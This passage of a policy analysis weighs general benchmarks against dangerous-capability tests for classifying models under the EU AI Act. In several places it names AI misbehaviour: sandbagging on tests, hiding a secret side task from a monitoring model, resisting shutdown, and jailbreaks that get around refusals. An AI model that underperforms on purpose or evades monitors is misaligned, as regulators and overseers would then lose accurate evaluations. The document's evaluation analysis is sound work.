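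Zhu cites a study of 60 benchmarks in which nearly half were saturated, with older ones more likely to be. The leaderboard he analysed includes newer tests of professional work and command-line tasks that could replace saturated ones, but only 96 of its 548 model configurations had scores on all 12 tests. Principal component analysis needs a fairly complete table of scores, so the regulator would have to run many of the missing tests itself or work with a small sample of recent models.

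Changing the basket also changes the formula, so a total of 1.2 in January might not mean the same as 1.2 in July. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index instead puts all tests on one scale by estimating the score that a model of a given ability would get on each. Models can then be compared even if they took different tests, and the scale still works when the field drops an old test.

Legal review could also delay updates. If the Commission set the formula in a delegated act, Parliament and the Council could take up to six months to review each update, so one might still be pending when the next was due. The Commission could put only the method in the act and let the AI Office update the figures, but a provider could argue that the figures are too important to leave out of the act because they determine who has to comply.

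### What the experts leave open

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a model has high-impact capabilities, but they exclude from their study the question of whether it is a suitable "technical tool or methodology" for classifying a model as a systemic risk under Article 51. That leaves the regulator to decide whether general benchmarks are the right basis for comparison.

Hobbhahn and colleagues mention several other limits. Nobody has fully shown what the components mean. The result is only as general as the tests, so a basket of only mathematics tests would miss most abilities, and coding tests would not show what a model can do in biology. Earlier studies found between one and three main factors, depending on which models and tests they used. The *ADELE technical blog*, written by researchers who prefer to measure abilities separately, attributes this partly to the choice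 of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence, and nobody has done the same for AI. For these reasons, Hobbhahn and colleagues want any policy that uses their method to allow for replacing it.

### Arguments for general tests

The simplest argument for comparing models on general benchmarks is the low cost. Most developers already run exams such as MMLU-Pro on their models, so a provider could calculate its total score from figures it has. Outsiders could check the score by running the same public tests, at least on models they can access. This would partly address civil society groups' complaints about providers' "self-declarations", because outsiders can verify exam scores much more easily than compute totals.

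General tests may also protect against risks that nobody has listed. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that models may develop new abilities, such as deception or strategic behaviour, as developers train them for longer, and that these could carry systemic risk. A regulator that tests only for weapons and cyberattack capabilities would miss them. A high general score puts the model in the upper tier, where Article 55 requires the provider to look for such abilities, although the score itself does not reveal them.

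The argument depends on new dangers appearing first in models that are strong overall. That is plausible for dangers that require planning and broad knowledge. It is less plausible for dangers that come from specialised training data, such as when a developer trains a model of moderate general ability on viral genomes.

### Arguments against general tests

Critics can say that these tests measure the wrong thing, because the Act is concerned with systemic risk and a model can score higher by solving algebra problems without becoming any more dangerous. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) notes that the Code of Practice lists specific capabilities and propensities that providers must evaluate, which is very different from a set of general exams. A provider that has completed the six tests still has to do nearly all of those evaluations.

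General scores can work for classification if dangerous models nearly always score high, because classification only needs to identify which providers must carry out a risk assessment. Similarly, a doctor can order further tests based on a blood pressure reading without knowing which disease the patient has. But this method would miss a dangerous model with a low general score, such as Model B.

Averaging can also be criticised, because strength in one subject can make up for weakness in another. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), the other Joint Research Centre study that measures ability, rejects simple averages of benchmark scores because tests differ in difficulty and in how many answers a model can guess. It tests whether a model is broad enough to count as general-purpose under Article 3(63), not whether it is among the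 best. The researchers rate how much each of more than 16,000 questions demands of four cognitive domains: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They then find the level of difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-4o averages 3.90 and Llama 3.1 405B averages 3.73, the same order as in the formula. The researchers do not set a threshold but discuss 4.0 as a possible one, which GPT-4o would narrowly miss, although they name it as a model that people would recognise as general-purpose. The method shows where a model is weak and can handle new questions without a new scale. However, it takes more work, and its four domains would not reveal dangerous skills any better than the basket does.

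Finally, a provider could try to get a low score by training its model to do badly on the chosen tests or by giving it a poor setup, such as too few tokens. Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that a low score would damage the company's reputation, since customers look at the same tests. They would also forbid training on the test questions and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch violations. If the regulator got a much better result with the provider's stated method, the regulator's result would count.

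Reputation is a limited safeguard because a company can honestly report one score to the AI Office under the prescribed conditions and advertise a higher one achieved with many attempts and worked examples. The three-step screen also makes cheating easier if failing a single test is enough to leave it. GPT-4o would have scored below 40% on GPQA Diamond if it had answered eight more questions wrong. The regulator would need to rerun the cheap tests on any model that narrowly failed. This is affordable for multiple-choice exams but harder for agent tests, where results depend heavily on the tools and instructions the tester provides.

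## How would a comparison on dangerous capabilities work?

To catch a model like B, the Commission would have to compare models on tests of specific ways to cause harm, and someone would have to choose the harms, the tests and the models that set the threshold. The Code of Practice makes some of these choices, but for models that the Act has already classified as systemic risks.

### The Code's list of risks

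The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) names four "specified systemic risks". A provider that follows the chapter must assess all four for every model in the upper tier:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks arise when a model enables attacks or accidents, for example by helping a beginner obtain a weapon or an expert build a worse one.
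- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

Of the four risks, all but loss of control involve a significant increase in what people can do, such as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for an attacker. Measuring this increase, called uplift, means comparing people who have the model with people who don't, whereas the Act compares the model with other models. Providers must also look for further systemic risks, for example to fundamental rights or democratic processes. Bias, which Recital 110 mentions, is not one of the four.

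An appendix lists 14 model capabilities as possible sources of risk. Four lead fairly directly to harm: cyberattack, weapons, serious infringement of fundamental rights, and manipulation. Another four concern control, including evading human oversight, self-replication and automating AI research. The other six are general abilities, such as working autonomously, planning over long periods, learning new tasks and using tools. Even the EU's list of hazards therefore includes much of what an agent test such as SWE-bench Verified measures.

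Exam-style benchmarks cover less of the Code's list of capabilities and propensities. In Bench-2-CoP, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks by the items on that list, and they reported a poor match. The language model will have misplaced some questions, but it would take a great many errors to make a good match look poor.

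In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web version of the text, the chairs who led the drafting said they expected only about 5 to 15 providers to have these duties, because the Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They urged the Commission to explore thresholds other than compute, "including capability-related considerations", but did not say which capabilities.

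### "Similarly safe or safer"

The Code lets providers skip some of the work when a new model is no more dangerous than one they have already assessed. The provider picks a "safe reference model" and may then treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk.

The reference model must meet three conditions. The provider must have completed the full risk assessment for it and found the risks acceptable, unless the model was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The provider must know the model well, which the Code assumes for the provider's own models. There must also be no other reason to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

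The provider then compares the two models, again under three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model's scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference between the models, for example in architecture or safeguards, could be expected to increase the risk materially.

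In the invented example below, a company compares a new model with its older, fully assessed one. Opinion shift is the average change in people's views, on a 100-point scale, after they talk to the model.

| Risk | Test | Reference model | New model | Scores allow "similarly safe"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Virology exam | 52% | 45% | Yes |
| Cyber offence | Simulated network attack | 18 of 30 steps | 26 of 30 steps | No |
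| Loss of control | Longest task completed half the time | 9 hours | 6 hours | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Opinion shift | 8 points | 8 points | Yes |

The company would have to assess cyber offence in full. For the other three risks, it could do without independent outside evaluators if the remaining conditions also held. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the clause "pretty broad ranging".

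Two published copies of the Code differ on which benchmarks count. A PDF copy dated 10 July 2025 requires only "relevant" ones, while the Future of Life Institute's web version requires benchmarks that measure both "general capabilities" and "systemic-risk-specific capabilities". In the example, if the new model also scored four points higher on GPQA Diamond, the web version would seem to rule out "similarly safe" status for all four risks. Under the PDF wording, the company could argue that a general science exam is not relevant to manipulation. Under either wording, a provider could hardly rely on general benchmarks alone, since a test that doesn't measure a risk is not relevant to it.

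So EU soft law already has a risk-by-risk comparison, but it can't simply be moved into Article 51. It applies only after classification, and a model that passes stays in the upper tier with fewer duties. It also binds only companies that have signed the Code. The September 2026 version of the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, plus xAI for the safety chapter alone, but not Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

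The reference models also play different roles. Under the Code, the provider wants to show that its new model does not exceed a reference model with acceptable risks, which is usually its own. Under Article 3(64), the reference is the best model in the world, usually a competitor's. A provider could not use a competitor's closed model as its safe reference, because the Code requires access to everything needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. A regulator making the comparison for Article 51 would have to obtain comparable scores from several rival companies.

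The Code also contains a much cruder comparison. A provider does not have to meet the chapter's security commitment for a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The Code does not specify which capabilities to compare, or how to treat a model that is worse at coding but better at virology.

### Vanschoren's two triggers

Of the proposals, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another of the Joint Research Centre's external studies, comes closest to using hazard tests for classification itself. Vanschoren also co-wrote the proposal for a basket of general benchmarks, and he presents the two, together with the study on reach, as parts of one recommendation. He worked from the third draft of the Code, which has the same four risks as the final text.

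His starting point is that high capability "does not directly necessarily equate to" high risk. A model that trails the leaders on general tests can still help someone carry out a cyberattack, and the top scorers on those tests are not necessarily especially dangerous.

He proposes a dual-trigger framework, in which a model could enter the upper tier through either its general capabilities, measured by the basket, or its "demonstrated harmful propensities", measured by safety benchmarks. At one point he writes that classification would rest on "a combination" of the two, which could mean that a model needs both. But he wants safety benchmarks to identify models that are not among the strongest, which is only possible if the second trigger works alone.

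Because safety testing is expensive, Vanschoren divides it into two tiers:

1. All general-purpose models take the basket of general benchmarks and some efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control, for example in simulated chats. A model that falls below a minimum capability threshold and raises no red flags usually needs no further safety tests.
2. Models above the threshold go on to targeted tests for risks such as CBRN and cyber offence. So do models meant for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, however weak they are.

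The tiers can defeat the purpose of the second trigger. Model B scores 70% on general tests and completes the whole network attack, but the first tier contains no cyber test. A threshold near the leading models' scores would exclude B before anyone discovered what it can do, while one near GPT-4o's level would let it through to the cyber tests. The first tier catches models like B only if the regulator sets the threshold well below the frontier, and then many more providers have to pay for the expensive tests. Vanschoren leaves the threshold to a multi-disciplinary expert group.

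The exception for high-risk uses is also awkward. A company that sells access to a model often does not know which customers will use it in hospitals, and the Act already regulates such uses through its rules for AI systems.

### Why a refusal test measures something else

Vanschoren describes safety benchmarks as a "propensity filter". One of his main examples is AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons. It tests a model with prompts in 12 hazard categories, designed to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers, and records how often the model gives one. Many models do so more than 10% of the time.

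A refusal test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, which depends largely on how its developer trained it to behave. Suppose Model B's developer trains it to decline almost all of them, and it answers 1% of the test's prompts. A small, weak model without guardrails answers 40%, mostly with vague or wrong instructions, and completes 2 of the 30 steps in the network attack. The weak model looks far more dangerous on the refusal test, but anyone who removes B's refusals has a model that can carry out the whole attack.

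A trigger of this kind would also conflict with the Commission's rule that safeguards do not count, because a provider could drop below the trigger by using a better filter to lower its failure rate. The Act's wording is another obstacle because Article 3(64) and point (e) of Annex XIII cover only capabilities. The Commission would have to rely on the phrase "an impact equivalent" in Article 51(1)(b), which more naturally refers to reach.

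Vanschoren's idea is better than the label "safety benchmarks" suggests, because several of the tests he lists under it measure ability, including tests of autonomous cyberattack and of how long a task a model can complete. Propensity also matters a great deal for loss of control, since a capable model that accepts being shut down is safer than one that resists. The Code separates the two more carefully, listing capabilities and propensities separately and requiring risk tiers to be "defined in terms of model capabilities", with propensities as an optional addition. The second trigger would fit the Act much better if it consisted only of tests of dangerous abilities, run so that refusals don't affect the results. Propensities could be left to the risk assessment that follows classification.

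### Weapons: exams and uplift trials

The easiest way to measure how useful a model would be to a weapon-maker is to test its knowledge. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about problems in laboratory work, some with photographs. For each question, the test-taker must pick every correct statement from a list. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions chosen to match their own specialities.

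On such an exam, a comparison with the leading models works much as it does on GPQA Diamond. With 322 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about five and a half points either way. If the best model scored 50% and another 46%, the regulator could not say with confidence that the second was worse. The human average helps interpret the score, since a model well above it knows things that specialists have to look up. But a beginner with such a model still might not be able to grow a virus, because much of laboratory skill is manual.

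Uplift trials directly compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to the two groups and give both the same harmless laboratory task or planning exercise. The score is the difference between the groups' results. If 30% of the people with the model succeed and 20% of the others do, the uplift is 10 percentage points.

Trials of a practical size give imprecise results. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on that result is about 12 points, so the true uplift could be zero. Comparing two models is harder still, because the difference between them is likely to be smaller than the difference between a model and no model. Researchers would need about 1,400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 35% success rate with one model and 30% with another. A regulator seems unlikely to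 do this for every new model. Results also arrive late. The only publicly known randomised laboratory trial with beginners used models from mid-2025, so it does not show what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

For classification, the Commission would probably have to use exams to rank models and occasional trials to check that the ranking means something.

### Cyber offence: simulated networks

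Models A and B attacked an isolated practice network, which testers call a cyber range. The steps of an attack include exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. Testers count the steps a model completes and how often it finishes the whole attack.

Those two figures can show different gaps between the same models. Suppose the leading model averages 24 steps over ten runs and finishes the attack in four of them, while another model averages 23 steps and finishes once. The second model nearly matches the leader on average steps but succeeds a quarter as often, though ten runs are too few to tell whether the difference in success rate is real. A one-in-ten success rate is also more dangerous than it sounds, because an attacker who can try 20 times without being noticed has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

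As with the agent tests in the general basket, the result depends on the set-up, so the regulator would have to give every model, including the reference model, the same tools, token budget and number of attempts. If nobody on the simulated network responds to alarms, a full score shows that the model can compromise the network of a poorly monitored company, but it is weaker evidence that the model could do the same to a bank with a security team.

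Vanschoren regards cybersecurity as "quite mature" compared with the other risks. In a moving comparison, its main problem is that cyber ranges become saturated, as general benchmarks do. Once several leading models finish every run, any model that also does so counts as matching them, even if the leaders could do far more on a harder network.

### Loss of control: METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete by itself. Its testers collect tasks, mostly in software, and record how long skilled people need for each. They run the model on every task several times and fit a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

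p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, k is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. With h = 4 hours and k = 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. These lengths are measured in human time, so a model with a four-hour horizon may finish in ten minutes what takes a person four hours.

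METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a time horizon of 214 minutes. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

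METR's time-horizon measure is hard to use for Article 3(64), at least until METR adds longer tasks, because it cannot reliably show which of two models is ahead if both have horizons above 16 hours. It can still rule out models that are clearly behind, such as one with a five-hour horizon.

A comparison could also go out of date quickly, because the leading models are improving fast. Vanschoren cites METR's earlier finding that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but the January figures show a doubling every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, a model that matched the leaders in January would have about a quarter of their horizon by July.

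The time horizon is an indirect measure of loss of control. A model that can finish two days of programming without help could do more damage if it ignored its instructions, but the test does not check whether it would ignore them or whether it could hide what it was doing. Testers can measure a model's ability to hide its actions by telling it to carry out a secret side task while another model watches for anything suspicious, and counting how often it escapes notice. Because the testers order the behaviour, this measures a capability, not the model's propensity to do it unprompted. Vanschoren considers evaluation of the whole area to be at an early stage.

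### Harmful manipulation: persuasion experiments

To measure persuasion, researchers ask people for their opinion on a question, let them talk to a model that argues for one side, and ask again. A control group talks to a model about something else or reads a text. If the first group moves by nine points on a 100-point scale and the control group by one, the effect is eight points.

Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, measured actions as well as opinions. AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

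A model would match the frontier if it changed people's opinions as much as the leading model did, in the same experiment and on the same topics. The topics would have to be the same because people change their minds more easily on some questions than on others. So a regulator could not compare an eight-point effect from a French study of tax policy with a six-point effect from an American study of immigration. It would have to include a leading model in every experiment for comparison.

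One cheaper substitute, OpenAI's MakeMePay, needs no volunteers. In this test, an AI tries to persuade another AI to hand over money. But it measures how well an AI persuades a machine, and a model could learn tricks that work only on other models.

Even good persuasion experiments cover only a small part of the manipulation risk the Code describes. The Code puts particular emphasis on long interactions in which people do not know or cannot tell that someone is influencing them. This is the most dangerous form of manipulation and the hardest to test, because researchers cannot ethically deceive thousands of volunteers about an election.

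### From four scores to one classification

A regulator with a test for each risk would still need a rule for combining the results. Requiring a model to match the leaders on all four would exclude Model B, whose only outstanding skill is cyberattack. Averaging would have the same defect as the general basket, because a weak virology score could offset a strong cyber score. The purpose of testing hazards separately suggests that matching the leaders on one should be enough.

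That rule makes measurement error a bigger problem. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing that a model matches the leaders. With four independent tests, the chance of at least one wrong match is about 19%. The regulator could reduce this by repeating any test that a model narrowly passes, or by requiring a clearer result on every test. It would also have to decide whether a match on persuasion should count as much as a match on weapons knowledge, given that the tests for persuasion are newer.

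### Fixed thresholds in company frameworks

The large AI developers have their own safety frameworks, which set levels of danger and the safeguards each level requires. The frameworks define each level by what a model can do, so a model does not drop to a lower level just because better models appear.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes a bottleneck that keeps attackers from working on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known threats, and Critical if it enables experts to develop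 dangerous new ones.

Anthropic draws a similar line between its thresholds CB-1, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, which concerns novel ones.

A fixed threshold and a moving comparison can classify the same model differently. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, the first of its models to launch at that level, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it placed its flagship GPT-6 Astra at Critical. A model that only just reaches High is now far behind the most capable model in cybersecurity. If the EU compared models' cyber capabilities with the frontier, that model would probably no longer match the frontier, even though it can do everything that worried OpenAI in February. It would still be High under OpenAI's framework.

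The results can also differ in the other direction. In a year when no model can do much harm, a moving comparison still classifies the leading models, while a fixed threshold may classify none.

Fixed thresholds give a clearer account of danger, but terms such as "meaningful help" and "well-defended" still require judgement, and the company that profits from the model makes it. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet concluded that it had not crossed CB-2. Both statements may be right, but an outsider would find it hard to check them. Companies also sometimes classify a model as a precaution. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without firm proof that it had reached that level, much as the Act presumes high-impact capabilities from a model's training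 compute.

Some frameworks also let a company proceed if competitors have released potentially unsafe models, on the grounds that its own model adds little to the danger. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the AI Office told signatories in July that such "marginal-risk" clauses should apply only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. A threshold with such a clause depends partly on a comparison with other companies' models.

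The Code requires signatories to have fixed, measurable levels for all four specified risks, including at least one above what the model has reached. This requirement fills a gap in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which does not track persuasion as a category.

The Commission could set a fixed threshold, like the existing one for compute, by presuming in a delegated act that any model able to complete a standard attack has high-impact capabilities. But a provider could try to rebut that presumption by showing that the leading models can do far more, since Article 3(64) would still define high-impact capabilities by comparison with them.

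### Secrecy, cost and unfinished tests

The questions in a weapons exam have to stay secret, so outsiders cannot check the score. This is a bigger problem in law than in research, because providers have a right of access to the Commission's file. A company whose model is classified as a systemic risk based on a secret exam will want to see the questions.

This problem has partial solutions. AILuminate mixes public and private prompts, so outsiders can see what the test is like without seeing all of it. The Code mentions "proxy evaluations for classified materials", in which a model does a harmless task that requires the same skills as a dangerous one. The Commission could also have independent evaluators confirm the results. The problem is smallest for cyber ranges, because describing an imaginary company's network endangers nobody.

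Another objection is the amount of work involved. Under the Code, giving a team that knows the subject at least 20 business days for a systemic-risk evaluation is appropriate in most cases, compared with at most three days of one person's work for a test in the general basket. Four such evaluations would be a lot to ask of a company whose model may turn out not to belong in the upper tier.

The regulator could use cheap exams to find borderline models and pay for the longer tests itself. The Code's "light-weight benchmarks" show that its drafters thought short tests were good enough for some comparisons. Vanschoren suggests shared testing facilities and open-source tests, which would help smaller developers most, though uplift trials would still be expensive.

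Usable tests exist for cyber and weapons knowledge, but tests of manipulation and loss of control are still developing. Vanschoren adds that many safety benchmarks cover very narrow topics and that some consist of questions written by language models, which can be unreliable. He wants public funding for better tests and a review of them every six months.

The regulator could start with cyber and weapons tests and add others later. This would leave out two of the Code's four risks at first, and a provider classified on its cyber score might complain that a competitor with a very persuasive model was not classified. The complaint would be fair, but it probably wouldn't overturn the classification, because Article 51 refers to "appropriate" tools and an unreliable test is not appropriate. Waiting until tests for all four risks were ready would leave models like B unclassified for longer.

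### Scores that hide what a model can do

To keep refusals from lowering scores, the Code requires evaluators to have access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and to check the results for refusals. They must also try at least as hard as likely misusers would to draw out the model's capabilities, for instance by giving it better tools or retraining it. Failing to do so is usually called under-elicitation.

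The choice of method can change a score a great deal. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what companies disclose about their methods. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it notes flexible token limits in cyber tests and, for some CBRN tasks, results that count as a success if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds 20% of the time on a single attempt would score 67% on that measure. If one company reported single attempts and another the best of five, the second company's model could appear to match a stronger one.

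These requirements apply to providers that are already in the upper tier and have signed the Code. A company disputing its classification does not have the same duties or incentives. Hobbhahn and colleagues count on damage to reputation to deter low scores on general benchmarks, but that deterrent is weak here because few customers choose a chatbot for its knowledge of nerve agents. Cyber is a partial exception, since developers do advertise to security firms. Outside cyber, a low score does the company no harm and saves it money.

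The Commission would therefore have to test disputed models with their refusals removed, using its own small staff or outside testers. Even then, it could not be sure of the results, because a model may recognise a test and perform below its ability, which the Code calls sandbagging. Records of how people use a model could reveal skills that the tests missed, but only once the model is on the market. According to CADE, the AI Office has recommended that signatories use such records to complement pre-release tests.

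## Do general benchmark scores predict dangerous capabilities?

Testing every disputed model for four kinds of harm, with its refusals removed, would take the AI Office a great deal of work. If general benchmark scores predicted the results, most of that work would be unnecessary, because the benchmarks would identify nearly the same models with less effort. If they predict the results poorly, the choice between general benchmarks and dangerous-capability tests determines which providers have the extra duties.

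Vanschoren warns that high capability is not the same as high risk. He also writes that high-impact capabilities are "strongly correlated" with the potential for harmful behaviour, but gives no coefficients. The two claims are compatible because a correlation across many models allows for exceptions. For classification, it matters how strong the correlation is and whether it holds among the models that are hard to classify.

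### Weapons knowledge and general ability

The clearest evidence that the two kinds of score move together comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, including tests of school mathematics, medical knowledge and common-sense reasoning. They used principal component analysis to reduce the 12 results to one general score per model, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance. They then calculated the rank correlation between the general score and each safety benchmark, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

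One of the safety benchmarks was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that test knowledge of biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity close to what an attacker would need. Ren and colleagues gave a lower safety score to models that knew more, so the paper's coefficients are negative. The table reverses the sign and adds GPQA, the graduate-level science exam, for comparison.

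| Test | Correlation with general score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biosecurity | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| WMDP, chemical security | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |
| GPQA | 0.777 | 0.772 |

All three hazard tests correlated more strongly with the general score than GPQA did, although GPQA is an ordinary science exam. The coefficients are about as high as the correlation of 0.815 that Ren and colleagues give for the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college-entrance exams. The sample of 26 models leaves some uncertainty, but the lower end of an approximate 95% interval for biosecurity is still about 0.73.

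The last column supports the compute presumption, at least for the models of that time. Ren and colleagues had compute figures or estimates for 21 of the 26 models, and among those, the models with more training compute nearly always had more hazardous knowledge.

The study is limited by the format of WMDP, which consists of short questions with four answer options. Many general exams use the same format, so a model that is good at exams will tend to do well on WMDP. Ren and colleagues can show that hazardous knowledge comes with general knowledge, but not that the ability to carry out an attack does. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer of a new model reports accuracies between 58.6% and 78.2% on WMDP's chemistry questions for the models it compared, where guessing would give 25%. The developer cautions that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate an operational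 chemical-weapons capability. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the caution is right, because choosing the correct answer out of four is very different from making a weapon.

The models that Ren and colleagues list are also old. They range from Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat, which has half a billion parameters, to Mixtral 8x22B, and none of them would be near the frontier now. More recently, Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found positive correlations between all 28 pairs of eight general benchmarks across 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. But no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Ren and colleagues' calculation for current models with a virology exam or a simulated network attack.

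### One ability or many that developers pay for

Whether the 2024 result will last depends on why the scores moved together. Epoch AI describes a "deep" and a "contingent" explanation. In the deep explanation, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so raising it makes the model better at everything. In the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. General benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

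The two explanations lead to different predictions about dangerous capabilities. If the deep one is right, a model that leads on science and coding exams will also be among the best at laboratory troubleshooting and network attacks, whether or not its developer intended this. If the contingent one is right, a model acquires a hazardous skill only when its developer trains for it or for something very similar. Developers have a commercial reason to train for cyber skills, because security firms pay for them and ordinary coding customers pay for related ones, but few customers pay for expertise in viruses. A developer could also leave virology data out of training with little loss to the model's other skills.

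Epoch AI finds a little evidence for the contingent explanation in its data, where the second component separates OpenAI's models from those of Anthropic, which concentrated on coding agents. It adds that developers now spend heavily on specialised training data, which would make less sense if improvement in one area carried over to all the others. Both observations are weak evidence and are compatible with a good deal of carry-over.

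### Refusals follow a different pattern

Scores on some safety benchmarks do not rise with general ability, but this is not evidence about dangerous capabilities. Ren and colleagues also tested three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Resistance to them had correlations of between −0.28 and −0.43 with the general score, so the more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to manipulate. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared how safely models behaved with their ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and found almost no correlation (about 0.10).

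These figures concern propensity, which Article 3(64) does not cover. Some propensities do correlate with general ability, though. Ren and colleagues found that models with higher general scores were more sycophantic, meaning they more often repeated the user's opinion back (a correlation of 0.668 once the sign is reversed).

Refusals also make the correlation between general and dangerous capabilities look weaker than it is, because strong models that often refuse get lower hazard scores.

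Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate knowledge from refusals more carefully in *FUSE*. They tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological topics, measuring how much hazardous knowledge each model showed on multiple-choice questions, how well it resisted a user who kept pressing, and how usable its answers were when it complied. The correlations between these measures ranged from 0.326 to 0.557. Models with similar knowledge differed widely in how well they resisted pressure, and models that resisted well did not give less usable answers when they gave in.

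How usable the answers are is closer to a capability than to a propensity, so the study suggests that a knowledge test imperfectly predicts practical help even within one hazard. The evidence is limited, though. With 12 models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so the true relationship could be absent or fairly strong. A language model graded the answers and scored them 18.4 points higher than human experts did on a 100-point scale, so Jin and colleagues use the grades only to rank models. They also found that knowledge rose within every developer's range of models over 41 months, which fits the 2024 result.

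### Why the correlation can fail near the frontier

A regulator can tell without a benchmark that a small model from 2023 is less advanced than the leaders. The doubtful cases are models close to the frontier, and a correlation across all models may be of little use for judging them. Suppose ten models have the following scores on a general exam and in the 30-step network attack.

| Model | General exam | Steps completed |
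|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 |
| 2 | 28% | 2 |
| 3 | 35% | 3 |
| 4 | 43% | 5 |
| 5 | 52% | 7 |
| 6 | 60% | 9 |
| 7 | 85% | 30 |
| 8 | 87% | 25 |
| 9 | 89% | 20 |
| 10 | 91% | 15 |

The rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. Models 1 to 6 have the same rank on both, so d is zero. Models 7 to 10 have differences of 3, 1, 1 and 3, and the squares add up to 20. With ten models, ρ = 1 − 120/990, or 0.88, almost the same as Ren and colleagues' figure for biosecurity. For models 7 to 10 alone, ρ = 1 − 120/60, which is −1. A regulator who used the general exam to pick the two most advanced models would choose the two that are worst at the attack among the four leaders.

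Real data are unlikely to be this perverse, but a milder version of the problem is almost unavoidable. Statisticians call it restricted range. General ability accounts for most of the differences in hazard scores when models vary enormously in ability. Among models of nearly equal ability, other influences, such as the choice of training data, account for a larger share. If r is the correlation across all models, and u is the spread of general scores among the leaders divided by the spread among all models, the correlation among the leaders is roughly

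r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.875 and u = 0.5, the correlation among the leaders is 0.67. With u = 0.2 it falls to 0.34, and general scores then account for about 12% of the variance in the leaders' hazard scores. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter around it at every level of ability. If developers specialise more as they approach the frontier, the correlation there will be weaker than the formula gives.

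A ratio of 0.2 is plausible. Ren and colleagues list general scores for eight models, ranging from −7.56 to 4.85, and the top two scores differ by 0.27, about 2% of that range.

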